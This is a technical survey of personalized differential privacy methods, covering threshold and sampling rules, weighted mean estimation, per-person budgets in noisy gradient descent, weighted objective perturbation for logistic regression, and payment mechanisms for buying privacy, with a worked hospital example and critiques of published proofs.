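The simplest way to stay within everyone's privacy budget is to run an ordinary private method at the smallest one. Changing any record then changes the output probabilities by at most a factor of e^(smallest ε), which is within each person's limit. But this can reduce accuracy far more than necessary, because a single patient who asks for ε = 0.01 would force the hospital to protect all 10,000 patients at that level.

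The threshold rule avoids this by choosing a level t, dropping everyone whose budget is below t, and running an ordinary t-private method on the rest. A dropped person's record has no effect on the output, and a remaining person's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^t, which is within their budget because that budget is at least t.

Jorgensen and colleagues proposed a compromise that keeps some of the strict records. The method includes a person at random with probability

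π = (e^(εᵢ) − 1) / (e^t − 1)

if εᵢ is below t, and always includes everyone else. It then runs any t-private method on the sample. To see why this satisfies the guarantee, fix the random choices for everybody except person i. Let P₀ be the probability of some set of outputs if the sample omits person i, and P₁ the probability if it includes them. The method run on the sample is t-private, so P₁ is at most e^t P₀. With person i in the dataset, the probability is

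(1 − π)P₀ + πP₁ ≤ (1 + π(e^t − 1))P₀ = e^(εᵢ) P₀.

A similar calculation gives the lower limit. The proof doesn't depend on how the t-private method works, so the hospital could use output perturbation, objective perturbation or noisy gradient descent. Chaudhuri and Courtade show that the sampling method also satisfies their definition when budgets depend on the data, even if the form of that dependence is unknown. This result requires the hospital to fix t in advance. If it sets t to the average of its patients' budgets, a shortcut that Jorgensen and colleagues suggest for public budgets, t itself reveals something about the budgets patients chose.

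As shown earlier, the noise at a fixed penalty depends on the number of people times ε, which gives a quick comparison for the hospital.

| Method | Patients used | ε of the calculation | Patients × ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest budget for all | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |
| Threshold rule, t = 1 | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 |
| Random inclusion, t = 1 | about 5,306 | 1 | about 5,306 |

With objective perturbation, the noise would change about 10% of predictions under the strictest budget and about 2% under either of the other two. Random inclusion barely improves on the threshold rule, because it keeps only 6% of the patients with the strictest budget.

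Lowering t keeps more strict records but requires more noise. Jorgensen and colleagues give the example of a count over 200 people, of whom 10% have some trait and 65% ask for ε = 0.1 while the rest accept 1. At t = 1, the sample misses about 12 of the 20 people with the trait, and the expected squared error is 152, nearly all of it from the missing records. At t = 0.2, the sample keeps almost half of the strict group, and the error falls to 100, about half from missing records and half from noise. The best t depends on the data, so finding it can use up privacy budget.

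Random inclusion also changes the number of records, which complicates guarantees based on replacing one record and keeping n fixed. In *Tight Bounds for Gaussian Mean Estimation under Personalized Differential Privacy*, Dong and Ge (2026) solve this by putting a blank placeholder in place of each omitted record, a technique they call diffusion.

Alaggan and colleagues keep every record but reduce its influence. Each input has a privacy weight v between 0 and 1 and a budget of vε, where ε is the same for all inputs. Before the calculation, their method multiplies each input by a factor small enough that the input can change the result by at most v times the ordinary sensitivity. Adding Laplace noise of the ordinary scale, sensitivity/ε, then protects that input within its budget. In a sum of glucose readings, for example, the method would multiply the reading of a patient with v = 0.1 by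 0.1.

Shrinking values works for sums, although it biases them downwards, but it doesn't work for every calculation. Jorgensen and colleagues note that it has no effect on a count of non-zero values, because a tenth of a non-zero value is still non-zero.

Alaggan and colleagues prove that their mechanism's output also partly hides the privacy weights, since changing one weight while the data stay the same changes the output probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε. That ε is the loosest privacy level, so the mechanism strongly protects a very cautious person's data but only weakly hides that they were cautious.

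They tested the method on a system that matches social website users who have similar interests. Each user gave separate privacy weights to the items in their profile. Cautious users got worse matches than the others. The score for unconcerned users fell only from 0.22 to 0.19 as the share of cautious users rose from 20% to 80%.

### Different limits inside noisy gradient descent

*Have it your way* (Boenisch, Mühl and colleagues, 2023) built personal budgets into each step of noisy gradient descent. Ordinarily, every record has the same probability q of entering a batch and the same cap C on the length of its gradient. For small budgets, the ε a person uses over a fixed number of steps is roughly proportional to qC/s, where s is the standard deviation of the noise added to the sum of gradients. A person with ten times the budget can therefore have either ten times the sampling probability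 or ten times the cap.

The Sample variant gives each group its own sampling probability. It starts with the noise that the strictest group would need, then lowers the noise in small steps and recalculates the probabilities until their average gives the intended batch size. The Scale variant gives each group its own cap. It calculates the noise that each group would need if everyone had that group's budget, then sets the caps in inverse proportion to those noise levels, keeping the average cap at its original value C.

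For the hospital's two halves, Scale caps strict patients' gradients at about 0.18C and loose patients' at about 1.82C. The noise is about 5.5 times smaller than it would be if everyone had ε = 0.1. No gradient in logistic regression is longer than 1, so the hospital should set C no higher than about 0.55. Above that, the loose patients' cap would exceed 1, which would add noise without letting in any more information from them.

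Boenisch and colleagues trained neural networks on images, with 34% of the records at ε = 1, 43% at ε = 2 and 23% at ε = 3. The table shows the share of test images classified correctly, averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset | ε = 1 for everyone | Sample | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.8% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 83.3% | 85.9% | 85.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 52.8% | 57.9% | 58.0% |

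The gains were smaller when 54% of the records had the strictest budget. The baseline in the table is easy to beat, because a threshold rule at ε = 2 would keep 66% of the images and double the budget. Budgets were also assigned to images at random in these runs, so images with strict budgets were similar to those with loose budgets.

Records with the stricter budget were slightly better protected in practice. In a test with half the records at ε = 10 and half at ε = 20, a membership inference attack separated members from non-members with a score of 0.537 at ε = 10 and 0.581 at ε = 20, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing. The difference was statistically significant.

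### Averages, the best-understood case

The theory is most complete for estimating an average. Suppose each of n people has a number xᵢ between −1/2 and 1/2, drawn from the same population, and the hospital wants the population average. It publishes Σ aᵢxᵢ plus Laplace noise of scale η, where aᵢ is person i's share and the shares sum to 1. One person can change the sum by at most aᵢ, so η has to be at least aᵢ/εᵢ for everyone. The expected squared error is then at most

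¼ Σ aᵢ² + 2η².

The first term is sampling error, which is smallest when all shares are equal. The second term comes from the noise and is smallest when the shares are proportional to the budgets, in which case η is 1/Σεᵢ.

Proportional shares can fail badly. Chaudhuri, Miagkov and Courtade (2023), in *Mean Estimation Under Heterogeneous Privacy Demands*, give the example of 999 people with a budget of 0.1 and one who doesn't care about privacy at all. The indifferent person gets the entire share, and the "average" is one person's number. The remedy is to cap the budgets at some level τ and make the shares proportional to min(εᵢ, τ). If s is the sum of the capped budgets and q is the sum of their squares, the error is at most

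(q + 8) / (4s²).

A person with capped budget r adds r² to q and r to s. Differentiating the formula shows that the error falls as r grows only while r is below (q + 8)/s, which is therefore the best cap. In their example, 1,000 people want 0.1 and everyone else accepts 0.5 or more. The best cap is (10 + 8)/100 = 0.18, so even people who would accept no privacy at all get ε = 0.18, and the estimate is more accurate than if they had a larger ε. Chaudhuri, Miagkov and Courtade prove that, for any list of budgets, no other method can beat this estimator by more than a constant factor.

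The next table applies the formula to groups in which half the people have ε = 0.1 and half have ε = 1. It gives the typical error, the square root of the expected squared error, for numbers that span a range of length 1.

| People | Strictest budget for all | Threshold rule, t = 1 | Best weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.150 | 0.076 | 0.070 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.019 |
| 10,000 | 0.0052 | 0.0071 | 0.0052 |

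With 100 people, most of the error comes from the noise, and using the strictest budget for everyone doubles the error. With 10,000 people, the noise at ε = 0.1 is small next to the sampling error, and dropping half the patients increases the error more than protecting all of them strictly. A single average is much easier to protect than a model with ten weights, so the looser budgets still improve the hospital's regression at a sample size where they no longer improve its averages.

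All these errors are calculated assuming that people's budgets are unrelated to their data. If 20% of the strict half and 10% of the loose half have diabetes, the true rate is 15%, but the threshold rule at t = 1 gives about 10% however many patients the hospital has. Chaudhuri and Courtade (2024), in *Private Estimation when Data and Privacy Demands are Correlated*, show that if half the people demand almost total privacy and the data of the two halves may differ arbitrarily, no private method's worst-case error shrinks as the group grows. They choose shares that balance the noise against this bias. They also propose a simple rule, shares proportional to 1 − e^(−εᵢ), which did well in their experiments whether or not budgets and data were correlated.

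Numbers without a known range need another step, because a single extreme value could shift the average by any amount. Dong and Ge treat data that follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Their method privately finds a range that contains most of the data, cuts off values outside it, and then applies the weighted average. With the budgets sorted from strictest to loosest, they prove that the error is, up to logarithmic factors, the largest value over k of

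σ / (ε₁ + … + ε_k + √(n − k)),

and that no method can do better. For the hospital this is about σ/100, the same as the sampling error without any privacy.

The same error is possible when the hospital must also hide who is in the data and so cannot publish the list of budgets. The method sorts budgets into bands, where the largest budget in each band is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest, and privately produces a coarse substitute for the list. This requires more people. For a strictest budget of 0.01, the minimum is of order 1,000 instead of 100, before logarithmic factors.

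### How much the threshold rule loses

Most studies of personal budgets compare their method with giving everyone the strictest budget. Cyffers and Ziani instead compared the best weighted average with the threshold rule, using the threshold with the lowest error. When some people want a budget of ε and others have public data, the threshold rule's squared error is at most twice that of the best weighted average.

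Let A be the squared error from the private data alone and B the squared error from the public data alone. The best combination of the two estimates has an error of AB/(A + B), which is at least half of the smaller of A and B. The threshold rule's error is no larger than the smaller of A and B, so it is at most twice the error of the best combination. The ratio gets close to 2 only when the two sources are about equally informative. With 10,000 people at ε = 0.001 and 12 public records it is about 1.95, and it falls quickly towards 1 as the proportions change.

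With two finite budget levels, the factor can exceed 2 but never exceeds 4. For two people with budgets of 1/2 and 1, the squared error is 17/8 for the threshold rule and 37/36 for the weighted average, a ratio of about 2.07. The limit of 4 holds because the weighted average's noise scale is 1/s, where s is the sum of the two levels' contributions. For at least one threshold, the number of people times ε is at least s/2, so that threshold's noise is at most twice as large and its squared error at most four times as large.

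The same argument gives a factor of m² for m levels, and Cyffers and Ziani show that the loss can grow at this rate. Suppose one person has a budget of 1, two have 1/2, four have 1/4, and so on for m levels. Each level adds 1 to s, so the weighted average uses a noise scale of 1/m. For the threshold rule, the number of people times ε is 1 × 1 at the highest threshold, then 3 × 1/2, then 7 × 1/4, and it stays below 2 however low the threshold is. On these data, the threshold rule's squared error is at least m²/5 times that of the weighted average. In general, the factor is at most the smaller of m² and (1 + log₂ n)².

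The original construction exaggerates the practical loss. With ten levels it has 1,023 people, and the threshold rule's typical error is 0.71 on a range of length 1, so always answering zero would be more accurate. The weighted average's error of 0.16 is also too large to be much use. With ten times as many people at each level, the formulas give errors of 0.071 for the threshold rule and 0.022 for the weighted average, a difference that would matter to a researcher.

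Cyffers and Ziani conclude that personal budgets usually improve little on a well-chosen threshold, which is also easier to audit and to explain to patients. They conjecture that something similar holds for tasks other than estimating averages, but nobody knows the best possible method for mixed budgets, even in linear regression. Their comparison also assumes that the people the threshold drops resemble those it keeps.

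### Groups that ask for more privacy

If the strict patients differ from the others, a model trained with personal budgets may predict poorly for people like them. Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *INO-SGD* for the two variants of noisy gradient descent. Under Sample, few strict records enter each batch, while under Scale they enter as often as the others but with much shorter gradients. Either way, the strict group has little influence on each step, even if it is as large as the other group.

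Their theorem guarantees that a small enough step lowers the average loss of both groups only if

1 + cos θ · (q₂n₂C₂)/(q₁n₁C₁)

exceeds a positive number that depends on the problem. Here θ is the angle between the two groups' gradients, and q, n and C are the sampling probability, size and cap of the strict group (1) and the loose group (2). For the hospital's two halves the fraction is about 10, so the condition fails once the angle passes about 96 degrees. This could easily happen if most patients with diabetes were in the strict half, because at the start of training patients with and without diabetes pull the intercept in opposite directions.

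The usual remedies for small groups don't work well here. Giving more influence to records with strict budgets would break their guarantee, and giving less to records with loose budgets would waste those budgets. Dropping the records that the model already predicts well would make the rest count for more, but adding one person could then change which other records the method drops, so that person's total effect could exceed their cap.

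INO-SGD drops well-predicted records gradually, in a way that controls this effect:

1. Sort the batch from the highest loss to the lowest, and shorten each gradient to its owner's cap.
2. Line the records up in that order, giving each a segment as long as its cap.
3. Give every point on the line a score of 1, except in a tail of fixed length at the low-loss end, where the score falls towards 0.
4. Multiply each gradient by the average score on its segment, add the gradients up, and add the usual noise.

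Suppose a new person with cap C joins the batch. Records with a lower loss stay the same distance from the end of the line, so their scores don't change. Records with a higher loss move further from the end, so their scores stay the same or rise. The total score, including the new person's, grows by at most C, the length of the new segment, so the sum of gradients changes by at most C. The privacy guarantee is therefore the same as for Sample and Scale with the same settings.

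Tian and colleagues tested the method mainly on image classifiers, with each data owner holding different classes of image and some owners asking for more privacy than others. Accuracy on the stricter owners' classes was about ten percentage points higher than with Sample and Scale, and overall accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. On the two datasets with many owners, accuracy on the least strict owners' classes fell moderately. No class had both strict and loose owners, which makes the imbalance as severe as possible, so a hospital where diagnosis and privacy budget are less closely linked should expect a smaller gain.

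The method matters most when people with a stigmatized disease choose strict budgets, which is also when the budgets reveal the most. Boenisch and colleagues advise keeping individual choices secret. Sample and Scale calculate their noise and limits from the number of people who chose each budget, so a hospital in this position would have reason to keep those settings secret too.

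## Logistic regression with a different budget for each person, 2023 to 2026

The best known way to compute an average over people with different privacy budgets is to give each person a weight that suits their budget and add noise once. *Striking a Balance* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2023) applies this idea to logistic regression by building the weights into objective perturbation. It aims to design a market in which a buyer pays people for the use of their records, but a hospital could also use the training method when patients simply name a budget.

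### The weighted objective

Ordinary training gives every patient the same share, 1/n, of the training objective. In the weighted version, person i has share aᵢ, the shares sum to 1, and the hospital minimizes

Σ aᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + b·w + (Λ/2)‖w‖².

The random vector b has density proportional to exp(−η‖b‖/2), so its mean length is 2d/η, and a larger η means less noise. The shares and η must satisfy aᵢη ≤ εᵢ for every person.

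This condition comes from the privacy argument for ordinary objective perturbation. Replacing person i's record changes only that person's term in the objective, whose gradient has length at most aᵢ, so the noise vector b that produces a given w changes by at most 2aᵢ. The noise density then changes by a factor of at most e^(aᵢη), which is within the person's budget. With equal shares and a single budget, η is nε and the method is the same as objective perturbation, apart from a correction discussed in the next pages.

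Adding the conditions for all n people shows that η can't exceed the sum of the budgets. Only shares proportional to the budgets reach this maximum. Equal shares use the records most evenly, but they limit η to n times the smallest budget.

### A bound on the error rate

To choose between these options, Anjarlekar and colleagues proved a bound on the misclassification loss. For weights no longer than a chosen length R, and except with a small probability, it is at most

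Σ aᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ)) + b·w + μ‖a‖ + σ/η,

where ‖a‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared shares.

The term μ‖a‖ accounts for sampling error. With equal shares it is μ/√n, the usual rate. With unequal shares, 1/‖a‖² replaces n as the effective sample size. For example, if 100 patients split the whole objective equally and everyone else has a share of zero, the term is as large as in a study of only those 100 patients. The term σ/η accounts for the noise, and with equal shares and the same budget ε for everyone, it is σ/(nε).

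The constants μ and σ depend on R, the number of features and the accepted probability that the bound fails. For R = 2, ten features and a 5% probability for each of the two ways the bound can fail, the published formulas give a μ of about 16 and a σ of about 1,700. For 10,000 patients at ε = 1, the two terms are 0.16 and 0.17. At ε = 0.1 the noise term alone is 1.7, although no error rate can exceed 1. The bound is therefore no use as a forecast, but it does show that a good choice of shares and η keeps both terms small. Anjarlekar and colleagues treat μ and σ as settings to tune.

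If μ and σ are fixed in advance, the best shares follow from the budgets alone. For any given η, ‖a‖ is smallest when the shares are as equal as the limits εᵢ/η allow. The best shares are therefore proportional to min(εᵢ, τ) for some cap τ, as they are for averages. With the constants above and half the patients at each of ε = 0.1 and ε = 1, the cap falls below 1 only when the hospital has nearly three million patients, so smaller hospitals do best by using each budget in full.

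### Half the hospital at 0.1 and half at 1

In the earlier hospital example, half of the 10,000 patients have ε = 0.1 and half have ε = 1, and the model has ten features. The budgets sum to 5,500.

| Method | η | Mean noise length | Effective sample | Shift from noise | Shift from sampling | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest budget for all | 1,000 | 0.02 | 10,000 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.7 |
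| Threshold rule, t = 1 | 5,000 | 0.004 | 5,000 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Shares proportional to budgets | 5,500 | 0.0036 | 5,990 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

The last three columns show how far the noise, the effective sample, and the two combined move the published weights. The distances are based on the earlier assumptions that Λ = 0.01, the exact weights have length 2, and patients are spread evenly in all directions, so the total curvature is about 0.03. The combined distance is the square root of the sum of the squares of the other two.

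Compared with applying the strictest budget to everyone, the threshold rule cuts the combined error by about two thirds. Proportional shares remove less than a tenth of what remains. The strict patients are half of the hospital's patients but carry only 9% of the weight in the objective, so including them changes little. This fits Cyffers and Ziani's conjecture that a well-chosen threshold is nearly as good as full personalization for tasks other than estimating averages.

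A hospital with more varied budgets can gain more. Suppose 100 patients accept ε = 10, 900 accept 1 and 9,000 want 0.1. Every threshold gives the same η of 1,000 and the same mean noise length of 0.02, and the best combined error is about 0.7. Shares proportional to the budgets reduce the noise to 0.007, but the 100 patients at ε = 10 get 36% of the weight in the objective, and the effective sample shrinks to about 710. Capping the budgets at 1 before calculating the shares works better, with noise of 0.011, an effective sample of about 3,300 and a combined error of about 0.43. The 100 patients who accepted ε = 10 also get the stronger guarantee of ε = 1.

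Like the earlier comparisons, these figures assume that patients' budgets are unrelated to their health.

### The determinant factor and the slack

The 2023 privacy proof leaves out the ratio of determinants, as Chaudhuri and Monteleoni's 2008 proof did. The 2023 version also limits the length of the weights instead of using the penalty in the objective above. It adds a penalty only later, to make the problem easier to solve. Without a penalty, the ratio can be arbitrarily large.

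A revised version of *Striking A Balance* repairs this. It includes the penalty from the start, limits every share to k/n for a constant k, and proves that each person gets a guarantee of

εᵢ + 2 log(1 + k/(nΛ)).

It then drops the extra term, the slack, from the rest of the analysis, on the grounds that nΛ is usually large. For the hospital with proportional shares, k is 1.82 and nΛ is 100, so the slack is 0.036. That adds little to a patient's budget of ε = 1, but it raises a budget of 0.1 by more than a third. In a study with 569 people, Λ = 0.01 and equal shares, the slack would be 0.32, and a person who asked for 0.1 would get 0.42.

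The slack can be much smaller, because the theorem applies the largest permitted share to everyone. An intermediate step of the proof bounds person i's slack by 2 log(1 + aᵢ/Λ), which is 0.0036 for the hospital's strict patients. This is never more than 2aᵢ/Λ, so it is at most proportional to the person's share, just as the main term aᵢη is. The hospital can therefore keep proportional shares and set

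η = Σ εᵢ − 2/Λ,

and every patient's total privacy loss stays within the budget they asked for, with no slack at all. For the hospital, η falls from 5,500 to 5,300, which lengthens the noise by about 4%. Using the tighter limit on the determinants from the discussion of objective perturbation, the amount to subtract is 1/(4Λ), or 25, and the extra noise is below half a percent.

### Shares chosen by looking at the records

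The proof covers shares and a noise level chosen without looking at the records. Anjarlekar and colleagues instead use the private data to minimize the whole bound over w, the shares and η together, which breaks the privacy argument in several places.

At the optimum, a person's share falls as the model's loss on that person's record rises, and it can fall to zero. Replacing one record therefore changes its owner's share. Since the shares sum to 1, it also changes other people's shares, so the training objectives before and after the replacement differ in more than one term. People's final budgets also depend on the records, but heterogeneous differential privacy requires budgets that are fixed independently of them.

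The choice of η causes a larger problem. The algorithm draws one random vector, tries a list of values for the average budget, and keeps the one with the lowest objective. If one patient's record changes the chosen average budget from 0.1 to 0.2, η doubles, and with ten features the noise density near zero becomes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as high. Published weights very close to the exact ones then become about a thousand times as likely, while a budget of 0.2 allows a factor of at most 1.22. If one record can change the chosen budget for only a small fraction of noise draws, a guarantee with a positive δ might still be provable, but neither version of the work proves one.

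The accuracy bound has the same weakness, because its proof also treats the shares as fixed. If μ is zero, the objective is linear in the shares, and the best choice puts as much weight as allowed on the records that the model already fits. The training loss is then low whether or not the model predicts well. Anjarlekar and colleagues saw this in their simulations, where a small μ gave a small training loss even when the model misclassified many people. As μ increased, the training loss rose, while the error on new cases first fell and then rose slightly.

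A hospital can avoid these problems by calculating the shares and η from the budgets and from constants chosen in advance, as the capped rule does. The privacy proof then applies, provided the hospital also accounts for the determinants. The hospital still has to choose μ, σ and Λ without using the private records, and both versions assume a small public dataset for this purpose.

### Two different logarithms

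The privacy proof and the accuracy proof also use different logarithms, and the revision does not fix this. The privacy proof takes the gradient of each person's loss to have length at most 1, which is correct for the natural logarithm. The accuracy proof needs the logistic loss to be an upper bound on the misclassification loss, which is true for base 2 but not for the natural logarithm. It also uses 1/log 2, or about 1.44, as the steepest slope of the loss, which is the value for base 2.

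If a hospital trains with the base-2 loss and the published noise, every gradient is 1.44 times as long as the privacy proof assumes, and the change in b is larger by the same factor. Before counting the determinants, a patient with a budget of 0.1 gets a privacy guarantee of 0.144, and a patient with a budget of 1 gets 1.44. If the hospital trains with the natural logarithm, the privacy argument holds but the error bound doesn't.

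The repair does not reduce privacy or accuracy. The hospital trains with the natural logarithm and divides the training loss by log 2 when it calculates the bound. The bound becomes larger, but it was already too loose to predict the error rate.

### Output perturbation with personal shares

*Personalized Differential Privacy for Ridge Regression* (Acharya, Boenisch and colleagues, 2024) handles personal privacy budgets in ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The method weights each person's squared error by their share of the total budget, aᵢ = εᵢ/Σεⱼ, finds the coefficients that minimize the weighted error plus the penalty, and adds noise to them. One person can change the coefficients by an amount proportional to aᵢ/Λ, where Λ is the strength of the penalty, so noise proportional to 1/(Λ Σεⱼ) protects everyone within their own budget.

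They also proved a bound on the distance between the published weights and the true ones, assuming that the outcomes follow a linear model with random errors. Its three parts are the shrinkage caused by the penalty, the privacy noise, and a sampling error proportional to ‖a‖. The privacy part falls as the sum of the budgets grows, while in ordinary output perturbation it depends on n times the smallest budget. On artificial and real data, their method was more accurate than both ordinary output perturbation and the random inclusion method of Jorgensen and colleagues. A journal version followed in 2026.

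Ridge regression needs a strong penalty for this to work. For the hospital's mix of budgets, the theorem gives noise with a mean length of about 37 at Λ = 0.01 and about 0.05 at Λ = 1. The squared error is steep when a person's outcome is far from the prediction, so under a weak penalty one person's data can change the weights a lot. The theorem also allows feature vectors with lengths up to √d.

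The logistic loss has a slope of at most 1, so the same idea needs far less noise for logistic regression. By the argument behind ordinary output perturbation, replacing person i moves the weights by at most 2aᵢ/Λ. If the shares aᵢ are proportional to the budgets εᵢ and the noise has density proportional to exp(−Λ(Σεⱼ)‖b‖/2), replacing person i therefore changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^(εᵢ). The proof involves no determinant, so it needs no slack. For the hospital, the noise has a mean length of 0.36, compared with 2 under the strictest budget and 0.4 under the threshold rule. The 0.36 is about three times the shift from weighted objective perturbation, but a hospital that wants a short proof and unmodified training software may still prefer output perturbation.

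### Paying people for their privacy

In the work described so far, each person chose their own privacy budget, but in Anjarlekar and colleagues' market the buyer sets the budgets and pays for them. Their design extends a market for estimating averages from *Optimal and Differentially Private Data Acquisition* by Fallah, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022).

Person i has a cost cᵢ for each unit of privacy loss, so a budget of εᵢ costs them cᵢεᵢ. The revision allows the cost to rise faster than the budget, so that raising ε from 1 to 2 can cost more than raising it from 0 to 1. The buyer doesn't know anyone's cost, and people may overstate theirs to get more money. They can't falsify their records, for example because the hospital already has them and needs only permission to use them. The buyer knows how costs are distributed in the population, where F(c) is the share of people whose cost is at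 most c and f(c) is the density.

The buyer wants to minimize the misclassification loss plus γ times the total payments, where γ says how much the buyer cares about money. The payments must make honesty each person's best strategy, and nobody may end up worse off for taking part. Both hold if a person who reports cost c receives

t(c) = c ε(c) + ∫ ε(z) dz, with the integral running from c upwards,

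where ε(z) is the budget the buyer would have set if the person had reported z. The first part repays the person's cost. The integral is a premium that removes the reason to lie. Suppose someone with cost c reports a higher cost r. Compared with the truth, they lose

(the integral of ε(z) from c to r) − (r − c) ε(r).

Under this payment rule, people can't gain by overstating or understating their cost, as long as the buyer sets a smaller privacy budget for people who report a higher cost. Roger Myerson developed this kind of payment for auctions in 1981.

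Averaged over all possible costs, the payment equals the average of ψ(c) ε(c), where

ψ(c) = c + F(c)/f(c)

is the virtual cost. If costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, ψ(c) is 2c, so not knowing people's costs makes the buyer pay twice as much on average. The buyer can therefore put ψ(cᵢ)εᵢ in the objective in place of the payments, and solve for the weights, shares and noise level together.

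The 2023 theorem also states that the payment it proposes for each person, ψ(cᵢ)εᵢ, makes people report their costs honestly, but in general it doesn't. Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the buyer sets a privacy budget of 1 − r for anyone who reports a cost of r. The table shows the payment minus the cost for a person whose true cost is 0.1.

| Payment rule | Reports 0.1 | Reports 0.5 |
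|---|---|---|
| Virtual cost times budget, 2r(1 − r) | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Payment with the integral, (1 − r²)/2 | 0.405 | 0.325 |

Under the virtual-cost rule, this person's payoff is five times as high if they lie as if they tell the truth. The average payment is one third under both rules if everyone is honest, so the virtual cost is correct inside the objective. The revision states the theorem that way, although its proof still ends by choosing the virtual-cost payment.

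The payment that gives people a reason to report their costs honestly is harder to calculate, because the buyer has to know what privacy budget each person would have received at every higher reported cost. That means solving the training problem many times on the private records. The payments depend on everyone's data, but the privacy guarantee covers only the published model, so a person could learn something about others from the size of their own payment.

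### What the buyer does with expensive people

An earlier market by Arpita Ghosh and Aaron Roth makes no assumption about how costs are distributed. When costs are unrelated to the data, it uses a threshold rule that gives the same budget to everyone whose data the buyer uses. Fallah and colleagues assume a known distribution, and in their market the budget falls smoothly as the cost rises. They also let people benefit from a more accurate result, as patients do when a study finds a treatment. They found that the buyer does at least as well when people trust it with raw data as when people add their own noise.

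In the logistic market, a person's share is proportional to

max(0, s − γηψ(cᵢ) − person i's loss),

where s is a level that makes the shares sum to 1. People with a high virtual cost get a small share or none. If people with high incomes ask for more money, for instance, the buyer will mostly leave them out. The revised *Striking A Balance* proposes raising μ, which pushes all shares towards 1/n and brings the expensive people back in. This does reduce the imbalance, at the price of higher payments. It does nothing about the information in the reported costs themselves, which is what the impossibility results of Ghosh and Roth and of Nissim and colleagues concern. Where people name fixed budgets and accept no payment, the remedy is less useful still, because equal shares mean the strictest budget for everyone.

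### Solving the buyer's problem

The objective multiplies each share aᵢ by a loss that depends on w, so it isn't convex in the shares and w together, and gradient descent could stop at a poor solution. Anjarlekar and colleagues substitute aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) and prove that the objective is convex in w and z if Λ is large enough. For a fixed η, gradient descent then approaches the minimum geometrically, and the buyer repeats the calculation for each η in a list.

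With the natural logarithm, the proof requires Λ to be at least 0.11 even when all scores are near zero, and about 0.26 if some people have margins of −2.3 or below. These values are 11 to 26 times the hospital's Λ, and a penalty that large would shrink its weights to a small fraction of their proper length. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, since the term μ‖a‖ also adds some curvature.

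The theorem assumes a convex set of permitted values, but after the substitution, the values of z for which the shares sum to 1 don't form one. With two people, the shares (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are both allowed. At the midpoint between their z values, each share is 0.3, so the sum is 0.6. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the algorithm finds the best solution, although Anjarlekar and colleagues reached the same solution from different starting points on the one real dataset they used.

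### A very large number of sellers

They also studied what happens as the number of people grows without limit. They assume that some plane separates the two classes perfectly with a margin m, that virtual costs have a lowest value p, and that many people have costs close to p. The misclassification loss plus γ times the payments is then at most

log(1 + exp(−m/√(pγ))) + 2√(σpγ + 2‖b̃‖√(pγ)),

where b̃ is the noise vector before scaling, with a mean length of d. The total payment stays bounded however many people there are, and the whole expression goes to zero as p does.

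The noise depends only on the sum of the budgets, so the buyer can spread a fixed total over more and more of the cheapest people. Each person's budget then shrinks towards zero and the effective sample grows, while the total bill stays the same, which is attractive for both privacy and cost.

The formula is informative only when pγ is tiny. With ten features, it exceeds 1 unless pγ is below about 0.00016, even if σ is zero. The proof also lets the permitted length of the weights grow as pγ shrinks but holds σ fixed, although σ is proportional to that length. With this corrected, the formula still goes to zero as pγ shrinks, but much more slowly. The assumption of perfect separation is unrealistic in medicine, where two patients with the same measurements often have different outcomes. Without perfect separation, the error can't go to zero however much data the buyer gets.

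### The breast cancer test

The only real dataset in this work is the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset, where the task is to tell malignant from benign tumours. *High-Dimensional Differentially-Private EM Algorithm* (2021), which used the same data to test a private clustering method, reports 569 records with 30 features.

Anjarlekar and colleagues drew each person's cost at random from a range whose maximum was five times its minimum. For each of several values of γ, they tuned Λ, μ and σ on validation data and averaged the results over 15 draws of the noise. As expected, the buyer paid less and misclassified more people as γ rose. In the revision, they compared the method with a version that sets μ and σ to zero, and the full method had a lower total of error plus γ times payments. They also sorted the records by one feature and gave the lowest costs to the records at one end. Performance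 was similar, which suggests that the method can tolerate some connection between costs and data.

The test shows that the algorithm runs and trades error against payments in the right direction, but it is weak evidence about privacy and accuracy, partly because 569 people is very few for a model with 30 features. If all of them were in the training data, the noise vector would have a mean length of 0.11 at an average budget of 1 and 1.05 at an average budget of 0.1. The slope of the data's part of the objective is never steeper than 1, so at 0.1 the noise would typically outweigh anything the records could contribute. The plots also show error and payments but not the budgets that people received, so a reader can't tell how much privacy people kept when the models were accurate.

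Setting μ and σ to zero also gives a weak baseline. Without μ, the optimization concentrates the shares on cheap people whom the model already fits. Without σ, it tends to favour more noise, because the trained weights usually point away from the random vector. This makes the noise term negative, and a smaller η makes it more negative. Neither version includes the more useful comparison with a buyer who selects the cheapest people, gives them all the same privacy budget and spends the same amount of money.

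### Buying from people one at a time

In the 2023 market, the buyer collects all the records and reported costs before setting any budget. In *Online Mechanism Design for Differentially Private Data Acquisition* (Anjarlekar, Etesami and Srikant, 2024), people arrive one at a time. Each person reports a cost, and the buyer immediately sets a payment and a privacy guarantee before receiving their record. The buyer must decide without knowing who will come later, and each decision depends on what the buyer has already bought. The payments give people no reason to misreport their costs and leave nobody worse off for taking part. The paper proves that the method approaches the best possible result as the number of people grows.

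This order also removes one of the privacy problems in the 2023 version, because a person's budget can't depend on their own record if the buyer sets it before seeing that record. The budget may still depend on the records of people who came earlier, and a complete guarantee would have to count what the budgets reveal about those records.

Kim, Yun and Jang (2026), in *Beyond Second-Order Information*, study a buyer who pays for more precise measurements instead of for weaker privacy. They prove that two kinds of measurement noise with the same variance can lead to different logistic losses.
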